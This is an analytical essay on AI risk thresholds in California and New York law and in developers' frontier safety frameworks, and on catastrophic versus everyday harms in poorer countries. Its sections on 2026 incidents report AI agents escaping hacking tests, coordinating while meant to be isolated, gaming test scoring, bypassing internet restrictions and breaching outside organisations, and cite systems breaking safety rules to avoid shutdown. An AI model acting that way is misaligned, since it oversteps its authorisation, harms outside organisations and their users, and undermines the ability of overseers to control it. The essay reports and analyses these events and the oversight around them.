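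Such numbers can change without any new evidence about harm. New York's legislators first set the threshold at harm to 100 or more people, then lowered it to more than 50 when they rewrote the law to follow California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Presumably they wanted companies to face the same standard in both states, which is a reasonable aim but has little to do with the victims.

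California's figure also appears in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company uses for both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models. The risks it covers include more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. The EU definition contains no such number. OpenAI also left serious injuries out of its version of the Californian threshold, although the word "including" means they could still be covered.

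OpenAI therefore uses two thresholds. A danger that might kill 500 people meets the threshold in its compliance document but not the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Developers have a good deal of discretion over their own thresholds, and the laws do not require the two thresholds to match.

### What a single-incident clause leaves out

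Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone release a poison that kills 60 people at once. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 60, or 0.6. SB 53 can cover this risk because it involves a chemical weapon and more than 50 deaths from a single incident. The law covers only "foreseeable and material" risks and sets no probability threshold for "material", but a 1% chance would be hard to dismiss.

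Now suppose a medical chatbot makes 5,000 errors, each with a 0.1% chance of killing the patient. The expected number of deaths is five, more than eight times as many as from the poison. None of these deaths would count under the definition, because each error is a separate incident with at most one victim, and medical error is not a listed cause. The same would be true of 500,000 errors, which would kill about 500 people.

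The single-incident clause matters even for listed causes. If a model with no human supervision tricks 600,000 people out of $2,000 each, the losses total $1.2 billion. A prosecutor could call this one incident because one system carried out one campaign, while the developer's lawyer could call it 600,000 thefts. SB 53 doesn't define "single incident", so the answer may depend on how a court views the technology.

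There are still good reasons to require that the deaths come from a single incident. A product with hundreds of millions of users will have some connection with more than 50 deaths a year almost regardless of its quality, just as cars and painkillers do. Without the clause, a product might be classed as catastrophic just because it is popular. Single incidents are also easier to trace to a cause, and sixty poisoned people arriving together can overwhelm a hospital that could have treated them one at a time.

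Some regulators give large accidents extra weight for reasons like these. Under Dutch planning guidelines for hazardous factories, an accident that kills ten times as many people is tolerable only if it is a hundred times less likely. In effect, this multiplies the probability by the square of the number of deaths. The poison then scores 0.01 × 60 × 60, or 36, while the 5,000 medical errors still score five. Anyone who accepts the Dutch rule can therefore say that SB 53's priorities are in the right order.

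But the Dutch rule only gives small accidents less weight, while SB 53 gives them none. Even under the Dutch rule, the scattered deaths are the worse problem once the chatbot makes more than 36,000 errors. The argument about overwhelmed hospitals doesn't justify ignoring those deaths, and it is weaker where the nearest hospital is already full on an ordinary day.

### What a money threshold does

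A threshold in dollars gives less weight to people in poorer countries, because they have less to lose in dollar terms. The Gambia, a West African country with fewer than three million people, had an output of about $2.5 billion in 2024, according to the World Bank. If an event cost it a third of a year's output, it would lose roughly $0.8 billion, which is below the $1 billion threshold in the Californian and New York laws. Few countries have lost a larger share of their output in a peacetime year.

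The comparison overstates what those laws cover, because they count only damage to property or loss of it. A court might not treat wages never earned or harvests never planted as property, because they are losses of income. OpenAI uses the broader term "economic damage", which would include lost output, but sets its threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than Kenya's entire 2024 output of about $120 billion.

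If an AI agent acting on its own emptied the accounts of two million Gambians, who lost $300 each, the total would be $600 million. That is about a quarter of the country's annual output, but it is below the money threshold. If the agent instead took $20,000 each from 60,000 savers in California, the total would be $1.2 billion, which is above the threshold. In the formula, the threshold weights each victim in proportion to what she had to lose. Only the Californians' loss would be catastrophic in law, although there are fewer than one-thirtieth as many of them and they may be able to recover sooner.

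Meeting either the money threshold or the people threshold is enough, so the Gambians could also be covered by the law through deaths or injuries. If the theft stops a hospital's power supply and more than 50 patients die, it counts. But if families run out of money and put off seeing a doctor over the following year, the deaths would happen one at a time, and it would be hard to prove that they belonged to the same incident.

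Because New York excludes lost share value, a fall in an AI developer's own share price does not count as a catastrophe. A bad week on the stock market can take billions off the company's value without hurting anyone outside it.

### The price of a life

Neither state law assigns a dollar value to a death. Many other risk assessments do, because an official who compares the cost of a safety measure with the lives it saves needs both in the same unit. The usual method is the *value of a statistical life*. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the group's value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not an amount for which anyone would give up their life.

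People with less money pay less, so the figure falls with income. Where a poor country has no surveys of its own, economists often transfer a figure from a rich one with this formula:

value in B = value in A × (income in B ÷ income in A)^e

The exponent e, the *income elasticity*, describes how quickly the value assigned to a life changes with income. Suppose a life in A is valued at $10 million and people in B have one-fiftieth of the income. A life in B is then valued at $200,000 if e is 1, about $1.4 million if e is 0.5, and about $28,000 if e is 1.5. The choice of e can therefore change the value assigned to a life in a poor country by a factor of 50.

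The best-known dispute about this took place in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. For its 1995 second assessment, a team of economists under David Pearce wrote a chapter on what climate change would cost. The studies they reviewed valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million, and one in the poorest countries at between a tenth and a fifteenth of that. Aubrey Meyer, who ran a small London campaign group, the Global Commons Institute, publicly attacked the figures. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, rejected the idea that the value of people's lives should depend on their incomes.

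Pearce's team refused to recalculate. They replied that the numbers measured what people would pay to reduce a risk, not anyone's worth. Governments then had to agree on a summary for policymakers, and they recorded in it that lives had not been valued equally in the literature and that life has a meaning beyond money. The economists objected to the summary, and the figures stayed in the chapter.

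Pearce had a point when the same people pay for safety and benefit from it. If a poor country's government had to value lives at $10 million, it might spend money on tiny reductions in risk when its citizens would much rather have that money for food. The reasoning fails when one group creates the danger and another dies from it. Most greenhouse gases had come from rich countries, and the question was what harm those countries should avoid doing to others. The amount victims could pay for their own protection has no obvious bearing on that question. A company in San Francisco that releases a model in Nigeria is in much the same position as those rich countries, although Nigerians also gain from using the model.

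Economists found a way to correct the calculation while keeping the method. In 1997, Pearce himself published a paper with Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol on giving greater weight to losses in poorer countries, since a dollar matters more to someone with less money. If a dollar's importance is inversely proportional to income, each dollar lost in country B counts fifty times as much as a dollar lost in A. A life valued at $200,000 in B then counts as $10 million, the same as a life in A. Whether the two lives count equally therefore depends on the weight w(g), which cannot be determined from surveys of spending.

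### The case for the thresholds

The death threshold in SB 53 looks generous by comparison. Fifty-one deaths in Lagos count as much as fifty-one in Los Angeles, with no adjustment for income. The law also places a high value on lives relative to property. More than 50 casualties trigger the same duties as more than $1 billion in property damage, which works out at $20 million a person. American federal agencies typically value a life at around $13 million. The comparison is rough, because the law also counts serious injuries and legislators were not trying to put a price on life. But the threshold clearly does not undervalue the poor as the 1995 figures did.

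Defenders can also say that the thresholds are meant to decide when certain duties apply, not to rank lives. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill presents those duties as disclosure, with no particular safety standard to meet. A developer has to publish a framework, assess its models against it and report serious incidents. Harms below the threshold are left to other laws, and New York's legislators wrote that their Act relieves nobody of other duties and limits no existing remedy. OpenAI similarly defends its much higher threshold by saying that its other safety work covers many lesser harms and that a high threshold keeps attention on the worst ones. How far this reassures someone depends on what other protection she has. A Californian has consumer law and a court she can reach, while for the Gambian savers the Act's threshold may have been the only part of American law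 that could have covered them.

Clarity is another advantage. A developer needs to know in advance what it must do, and a regulator needs something it can prove. "More than 50 people" is easier to apply than "serious harm to vulnerable communities" because investigators can count deaths after an accident, whereas lawyers could argue for years about what the second phrase covers.

Before an accident, nobody can calculate whether a model is more likely to cause 45 deaths or 55. OpenAI says that its tests before release measure proxies, such as how much a model helps a novice with a known biological threat, and that the final decision is a judgement based on all the evidence. A model that gives real help with a nerve agent would exceed a threshold of 50 deaths and one of 100, so New York's change from one to the other probably made little practical difference. The list of causes and the single-incident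 clause have a much greater effect on who gets protection, but politicians mention neither when they quote the number of deaths.

Equal treatment of deaths also depends on the word "foreseeable". The definition includes patients in Lagos, but an assessor can still miss them if the developer has never looked at how hospitals there use its model. The developer could then truthfully say that it did not foresee a disaster in those hospitals.

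Lower thresholds can work. SB 53 already requires developers to report any death or bodily injury that results from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, normally within 15 days. The European Commission's definition of a "serious incident" with an AI system also covers a single death. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report such incidents to the authorities of the EU country where they happened, so they would not have to report a death in Nigeria.

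Drug regulation shows that a reporting system can count harm to one person in another country. A company that sells an approved medicine in the United States must report every serious and unexpected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, even if the patient was abroad. The agency combines these reports, and a pattern of injuries can lead to a new warning or a withdrawal. An AI developer would find this harder with a chatbot, because it often doesn't learn what a user did with an answer. It could at least start by collecting reports from the hospitals and health services that use its model under contract.

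## What developers' own frameworks protect

Developers test a model and decide to release it before any hospital has an injury to report. They usually do so under a policy they wrote themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, lists twelve companies with such a policy. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta work in much the same way. Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with a threshold. If the model has crossed it, they add safeguards, and someone senior then decides whether to release the model.

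### From the first test to the release

The tests start from *threat modelling*, in which experts work out how somebody could use the model to cause a disaster and which abilities the model would need. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, the company's staff choose the threats, sometimes with outside experts. The threats include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. One of the cyber scenarios is mass fraud, in which AI runs tens of thousands of fake accounts and slowly wins its victims' trust. Because losses spread over many people can count in that scenario, the framework might cover the Gambian savers if a swindler had used AI to rob them, but it would not cover the woman in Lagos with the wrong dose.

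At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model a risk level, based mainly on tests of a version without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an "alert threshold" below the actual risk threshold, so that staff have time to react. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the report is adequate.

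The safeguards depend on the threat. If a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic screens questions and answers with *classifiers*, separate programs that block dangerous content. This benefits possible victims of an attack, wherever they live. It also benefits the company, which would not want its product linked to an epidemic, so at this step the two interests mostly coincide.

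A developer's interests and the public's can diverge at the release decision, because a finished model earns nothing until customers can use it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make that decision and inform the board afterwards. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides, and at OpenAI, company leaders do. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming one. All these people have good reason to avoid a disaster that could ruin their employer, but much less reason to worry about a fault that harms people who will never sue or switch to a competitor.

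Employees can complain, but not always to someone independent. Meta is setting up a confidential channel for complaints about breaches of its framework, but the recipients of every complaint will include the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Anthropic's staff can bypass its Responsible Scaling Officer, and any complaint about that officer's conduct goes to a board member.

### Thresholds that the developer can redraw

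In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that it had relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule this out. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a much higher one in a new version of the policy.

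Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so the public lost less than this sequence suggests. But the company no longer has to write such a case for models at the lower level of ability. It has since reworded the new threshold twice. Under the July wording, a model that greatly speeds up AI research does not cross the threshold if other sources of progress slow down by as much.

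Anthropic's explanation is that nobody yet knows how to measure these things well. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) used biology as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. An outside regulator would face the same difficulty, but here the company being assessed also decides how to resolve the doubt. Anthropic says it has chosen caution in such cases and added the safeguards.

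The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed "internally defined" risk thresholds. It describes evaluation methods as underdeveloped and the institutions that could assess models independently as "embryonic". Outsiders therefore have little means of checking whether a model that passed at one company would pass at another. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds that OpenAI's rules generally don't state how certain the company must be that a safeguard works.

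### When a competitor is less careful

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment, which most readers had taken as a promise to pause if necessary.

The main reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful developer stops while its competitors carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that unclear test results had made it hard to persuade others to act, and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some protections were also more than a single company could achieve. RAND, an American research institute, describes its highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

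The old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same thresholds without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund think the company failed to correct that impression. They also think the old rule had a flaw that Anthropic had an interest in fixing, because it gave a developer a strong motive not to notice when it had crossed a threshold that required it to stop.

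Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a model that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. It can also pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so. Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively but came to think it was better than a promise the company would not keep. They note that it did not lower any existing safeguards, but worry that other developers will copy the retreat without copying the new Risk Reports.

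OpenAI can also relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it will first check that any such change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it will announce the change. Google DeepMind applies the idea to individual releases, reasoning that if an equally capable model with few safeguards is already public, another one probably adds little risk.

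That reasoning works for misuse, because a poisoner who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. It fails for harm that a model does on its own, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does additional damage no matter how many other agents do the same. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this, since it lists rival models as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse but not those against models that evade human control. Even for misuse, the argument becomes circular once several developers use it, because each can cite the others' weak safeguards as the reason for its own.

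If comparison with competitors plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the report. The trustees represent a broader interest than the shareholders', but they are still part of the company's own governance.

### The model as property

A model's *weights* are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. All four developers treat protecting weights from theft as a safety measure, though it also protects their investment.

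A developer would guard its weights even without a safety policy, but only up to the value of what it stood to lose. In a hypothetical example, a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $20 billion in damage from attacks. An extra security measure costs $300 million and makes a theft five percentage points less likely. It reduces the developer's expected loss by only $100 million, so it is a bad investment for the company, even though it reduces the total expected loss by $1.1 billion. A framework protects the public from weight theft only if it makes the developer buy measures like this.

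The commitments are weakest on this point. Anthropic has kept the security it already had, but protection against state-backed thieves now appears only among its recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind recommends a moderate level of security for models that are very good at cyberattacks, partly because stronger security would bring "costs to innovation". It recommends much more for a model that could replace any of its AI research teams, but insists that the whole field must adopt that level. At its highest risk level, Meta restricts access to the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition it doesn't attach to the level below.

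There are reasonable arguments for this restraint. Tighter security can slow research, delaying medicines as well as profits, and one company's strong security achieves little if thieves can steal an equally good model from a competitor. Secrecy also disadvantages countries that build no frontier models. The scientists on the United Nations panel found that most member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. Open weights would help these countries inspect, audit and adapt the systems.

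### What outsiders may see

Anthropic has to obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. People within the company's own structure judge whether both conditions are met. When Anthropic introduced the rule in February 2026, it said that its models did not yet require a review, although it was running trials. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand a review at any time.

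As written, the review looks fairly strong. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, they see almost everything, and they can publish criticism of the report and the cuts. They are not allowed to reveal trade secrets, which include a model's design, size and cost. A separate annual review by an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not assess whether its decisions were good.

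Meta also removes trade secrets from its published reports and brings in outside experts "where appropriate". Google DeepMind's governance section is one short paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, calls that section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

Some secrecy protects the public, because a full account of how a model helps someone make a nerve agent would be dangerous. But the developer also decides what expert testers look for, so a tester given a month's access and a list of weapons questions will not find out how the model answers a midwife who asks for help in Hausa.

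### Agents that got out in 2026

Some of the tests have harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. METR published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

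Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the company had set up some tests incorrectly, so its models attacked real targets. In June, an AI agent also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | Whose systems | When it happened | When it came out |
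|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An American company | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic's faulty tests | Three organisations; a malicious program also ran on 15 systems | From April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| Medicare portal | Australia's public health insurance scheme | June | The Australian government learned of it in September |

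Hugging Face could detect an intruder and had an audience that would listen, and the public knew within three days of the attack's end. The Australian government waited between two and four months to find out. Access to a portal does not prove that anyone read patient files, and a developer may need time to discover what its agents did. But if records were exposed, patients could do nothing to protect themselves during those months, and officials could not examine the evidence while it was fresh.

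### Why the developers paused

Developers also stopped work in 2026 even though doing so set them back. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the highest cyber threshold in its framework. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It also stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

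In late September, OpenAI paused training and most other work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests.

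If frameworks bind developers, we would expect pauses when a test result crosses a threshold, even if no one outside is watching, whereas if developers act mainly when they themselves are exposed, we would expect pauses after public embarrassment. OpenAI's decision of 7 August fits the first explanation well, because its framework already defined "critical" and the company acted while the result was still uncertain. But only 18 days earlier it had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so it also had strong reason to be careful with a model that was better at hacking. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached "critical", the highest threshold. Crossing that threshold delayed the start of the model's release until 3 September and led OpenAI to restrict its most dangerous cyber skills.

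Anthropic's summer pause fits the second explanation better. After its models breached three organisations, the company halted outside tests of their hacking skills and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. Its framework hardly bears on this decision, since it had no threshold for this danger. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 had removed all mention of cyber operations, which had never been a formal category in the policy.

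The shelving of GPT-6.1 is harder to classify. OpenAI reportedly dropped the planned product because of the model's behaviour in private tests, which had harmed nobody outside the company. But by then a US senator was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and another escape would have been very damaging to the company.

In a clearer case, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025, although it wasn't sure its model needed them and no scandal had forced it to act. The company described the burden as reasonable. That same month, it narrowed its standard for protecting model weights to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, on the ground that they added little to the risks in question. The frameworks do seem to bind developers when compliance is manageable. When compliance might stop the business, the evidence from 2026 doesn't show whether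 developers were following their policies or responding to pressure, because every pause came after the July attack.

A company that fears lawsuits and hearings may be as careful as one that follows its own rules. But care motivated by that fear extends only to people who can bring a lawsuit or call a hearing.

### Whether a less powerful country would have heard

Australia learned late even though it is rich and a close ally of the United States, where the largest developers have their headquarters. Without a matching case from a poorer country, any comparison has to rest on indirect evidence.

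Hugging Face detected its intruder itself, but a health ministry without a strong security team would probably depend on the developer to notice an intrusion and warn it. UNDP's regional figures on how long organisations take to detect a cyberattack suggest that this ability is uneven. A ministry that did receive a warning might struggle to evaluate it because, according to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

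The frameworks contain little that such a ministry could invoke. Google DeepMind aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Meta promises to report critical incidents "as appropriate". Neither company commits to telling the government of the country where the damage occurs. If Anthropic confirms a breach of its policy that creates a serious safety risk, it must promptly inform its board, and it "may" inform the public.

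A small country might still hear about an intrusion quickly, because a phone call takes a developer little effort and a cover-up that a journalist later exposes could do it serious harm. Australia's long wait also suggests that leverage does not speed up notification. Leverage probably matters more afterwards, when a government wants to see the logs, question executives or claim compensation, and a country where the developer has no office and few paying customers has less to bargain with. The lack of known cases from such countries is poor evidence that they are safe, because intrusions there may have gone undetected or unreported.

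## Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

Most frontier frameworks cover the same few threats: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks such as a break-in at a health ministry, and loss of control over AI. Critics think this list leaves out the harms that people in lower-income regions are most likely to suffer, such as losing a welfare payment. Other writers, including some from those regions, reply that the list covers the dangers that would hurt people there most.

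### How a threat gets onto the list

Threat modelling starts with a disaster and works backwards, so it tends to identify events that could kill many people at once. OpenAI also wants the dangers on its main list to be new and testable, while other developers rely more on their experts' judgement.

The usual threats qualify for different reasons. Biological weapons require expertise, which a model might supply, and a contagious germ keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. Chemical weapons also require expertise, though they don't spread from person to person. Treaties already ban both kinds of weapon. Cyberattack skills are easy to test because a computer can check whether an attack worked, and scores have risen quickly. The United Nations panel on AI reports that the best models of 2026 reproduced 83.1% of the known software flaws in a standard test, compared with 22.6% a year earlier.

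Loss of control is on the list because the threat would come from the developer's own product, and the developer is best placed to prevent it. According to the panel, there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and some systems have broken safety rules in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

A refused loan meets almost none of these conditions. It causes no immediate deaths, lenders refused loans long before AI, and a developer can't reproduce the decision without the lender's rules and records. The conditions therefore keep refused loans off the list, even though nobody decided that borrowers don't matter.

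Expert reviews can narrow the subject in a similar way. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio (2026) worked with more than 100 experts to review the capabilities, safety and "emerging risks" of general-purpose AI. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, so the review was not the work of a few companies. But a program that only scores loan applications falls outside this focus, because it isn't general-purpose AI and refusing credit to poor people is a long-standing harm.

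### Model risks and deployment risks

Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (July 2026), she separates two kinds of risk. *Model risks* come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help with a weapon. *Deployment risks* come from what happens when an institution uses the system in a particular society, and include discrimination, surveillance and decisions that nobody can challenge.

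One of her examples is a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of finance. Suppose a lender builds its system from the records of people with payslips and bank statements. A market trader who deals in cash has neither, so she gets a low score and no loan. Without a loan she can't build a repayment record, so her score is low again the next year. The lender sees repayments only from the people it approved, so its own figures can look excellent and it may never learn that she would have paid.

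Orembo also mentions digital identity schemes that people cannot realistically refuse, and automated welfare systems with no appeal. The harm a welfare system does can depend heavily on the appeals process, which is outside the software. If a system wrongly stops payments to a different 1,000 families each month, and appeals restore the money within a month, about 1,000 families are without payments at any moment. With no appeal, 12,000 families are without payments by the end of the year, even though the error rate is the same.

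She accepts that the dangers on the developers' lists deserve attention. But she objects that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm elsewhere, because its surroundings have changed. She doesn't identify any particular lender or ministry, so her article explains how such harms arise but can't show how common they are.

The United Nations panel has some evidence that surroundings matter this much. In India, AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The panel credits the result partly to an existing network of clinics that made sure patients got treatment after diagnosis. It also compares the American and Danish labour markets. American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI have seen employment fall by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel infers that institutions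 shape the outcome. That is plausible, but the American figure covers only young workers, and the two countries differ in many other ways.

Orembo's two categories overlap more than she allows. She counts a medical translation that fails in an untested language as a deployment risk, but the developer could have found the fault in its own laboratory. She classes cyberattack as a model risk, but it does far more damage where nobody updates the computers. Asking where evidence of a harm would appear is a more useful way to judge a framework. Evidence that a model can help with a nerve agent appears in tests before release, whereas evidence of harm to the market trader exists only in the lender's files, if it exists at all.

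### The case against a catastrophic focus

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made an early statement of the critics' argument in the journal *Science*. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they observed that big AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that AI safety needed a "sociotechnical" approach. As Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, this means studying a system's risks together with the society around it. They wanted this approach for both current harms and the potential dangers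 of advanced AI.

Applied to lower-income regions, the argument is that most of the harm AI does there arises after release, in places that laboratories never see. Because safety frameworks act on what laboratories can measure, they would miss this harm, and nobody would prevent it.

The claim about measurement has good support. According to the United Nations panel, companies largely design their own assessments, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Developers can study how people use a model after release, but they have no common standard for doing so while protecting privacy. If people download a model and run it on their own machines, the developer may see nothing. Orembo quotes Costa Rica's science minister, who told a UN meeting in Geneva that concentrated AI infrastructure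 leads to concentrated evidence about its risks.

The claim that most of the harm arises after release is harder to establish, because much of that harm has not been measured. Anyone who says that the unmeasured harms are larger is partly guessing. But researchers have counted a few of the harms. The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images). A threshold based on deaths would not capture this harm, yet it is hard to call it a minor side effect of the technology.

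The conclusion that nobody prevents these harms goes too far, because a frontier framework is only one of several instruments and often the wrong one. The credit score may come from a small program that no frontier developer worked on, in which case a developer's better weapons test can't help the market trader. A banking regulator could help by requiring lenders to give reasons for a refusal or to test their scores on people without payslips. The panel notes that such specialised systems are easier to govern in high-stakes fields than general-purpose ones. The critics can answer that some countries have no regulator able to enforce such a rule.

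Some people object to extending the word "safety" to cover everyday harms. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the confusion of terms "totally absurd". His example was the number of Muslim women in headscarves in AI-generated pictures, which is easier to dismiss than a family's loss of income. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues instead that people should judge each effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, whether or not the field has traditionally counted it as safety. That rule is sensible, but following it requires estimates of both everyday and catastrophic harm, and so far the laboratories have put much more work into estimating catastrophic harm.

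### The case for a catastrophic focus

Several researchers from lower-income regions think their governments should worry more about the most advanced AI. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expected that within five to ten years there would be AI systems that could do most valuable mental work at least as well as people. Their paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, describes six ways such systems could do more damage in the Global South than elsewhere.

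One of the six risks is that poorer countries, many of which have grown by offering cheap labour, lose their main advantage if companies in rich countries bring the work home and automate it. Another is that armed groups could acquire AI-guided weapons from foreign backers or smugglers, as some already acquire drones. Countries with frequent conflicts would suffer most. Governments could use AI to watch and punish their critics, with less need for police and soldiers who might refuse an order. People in countries such as Brazil and India might be easier to manipulate, because surveys find that they trust AI more than people in richer countries do. AI systems could displace local cultures by spreading the Western values in their training data. Finally, a system with goals of its own could kill very large numbers of people, which Abungu and colleagues consider especially unjust where the victims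 neither built the technology nor gained much from it.

The paper is an argument about the future, and it generalises about more than 130 countries with very different governments and economies. It still counters the common assumption that people with urgent problems can leave the most advanced AI to others, because a weak economy and corrupt courts are reasons to expect more damage from a powerful new technology.

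In 2022, criminals attacked more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica with ransomware, software that locks files until the owner pays. The government declared a national emergency. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) put the cost at about 2.4% of the country's annual output. They expect AI to make such attacks more frequent and more severe.

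Wiaterek and colleagues also deny that safety is a luxury for rich countries. They point to M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile payment service that people adopted widely, partly because they trusted its security. The comparison supports spending on the security of everyday services, but it doesn't show that Kenyans would gain as much from testing whether a model can help make a weapon.

The United Nations panel concludes that the Global South is "disproportionately exposed" to AI risks because countries there rely on foreign software, have less capacity to limit damage or recover from it, and have gaps in data that make AI systems work less well in local conditions. These problems apply to a failed welfare system as much as to a cyberattack. Orembo cites the panel to support her case, but an advocate of catastrophic-risk work could cite the same finding just as fairly.

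### What a 1918-type pandemic would do

The best numbers on unequal exposure to catastrophe come from research on influenza. In a 2006 *Lancet* study, *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues estimated how many people would die if a pandemic like that of 1918 to 1920 struck again. They measured the pandemic's toll as the difference between death rates in the pandemic years and rates before and after. According to NEJM Clinician, they had good enough records for 27 countries, 24 American states and nine Indian provinces. They worked out how the toll varied with income per head and applied that relationship to the world of 2004.

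HealthDay's *New flu pandemic could kill 62 million people* reports that death rates in the 1918 flu pandemic differed more than thirtyfold between countries and were highest in the poorer ones. A similar pandemic in 2004 would have killed 62 million people (likely range 51 to 81 million), 96% of them in the developing world.

The 96% partly reflects population. Developing countries had roughly 80 to 85% of the world's people in 2004, so they would have had most of the deaths even if everyone had faced the same risk. But exposure was also unequal, because on these figures someone in a developing country was between four and six times as likely to die as someone in a rich one.

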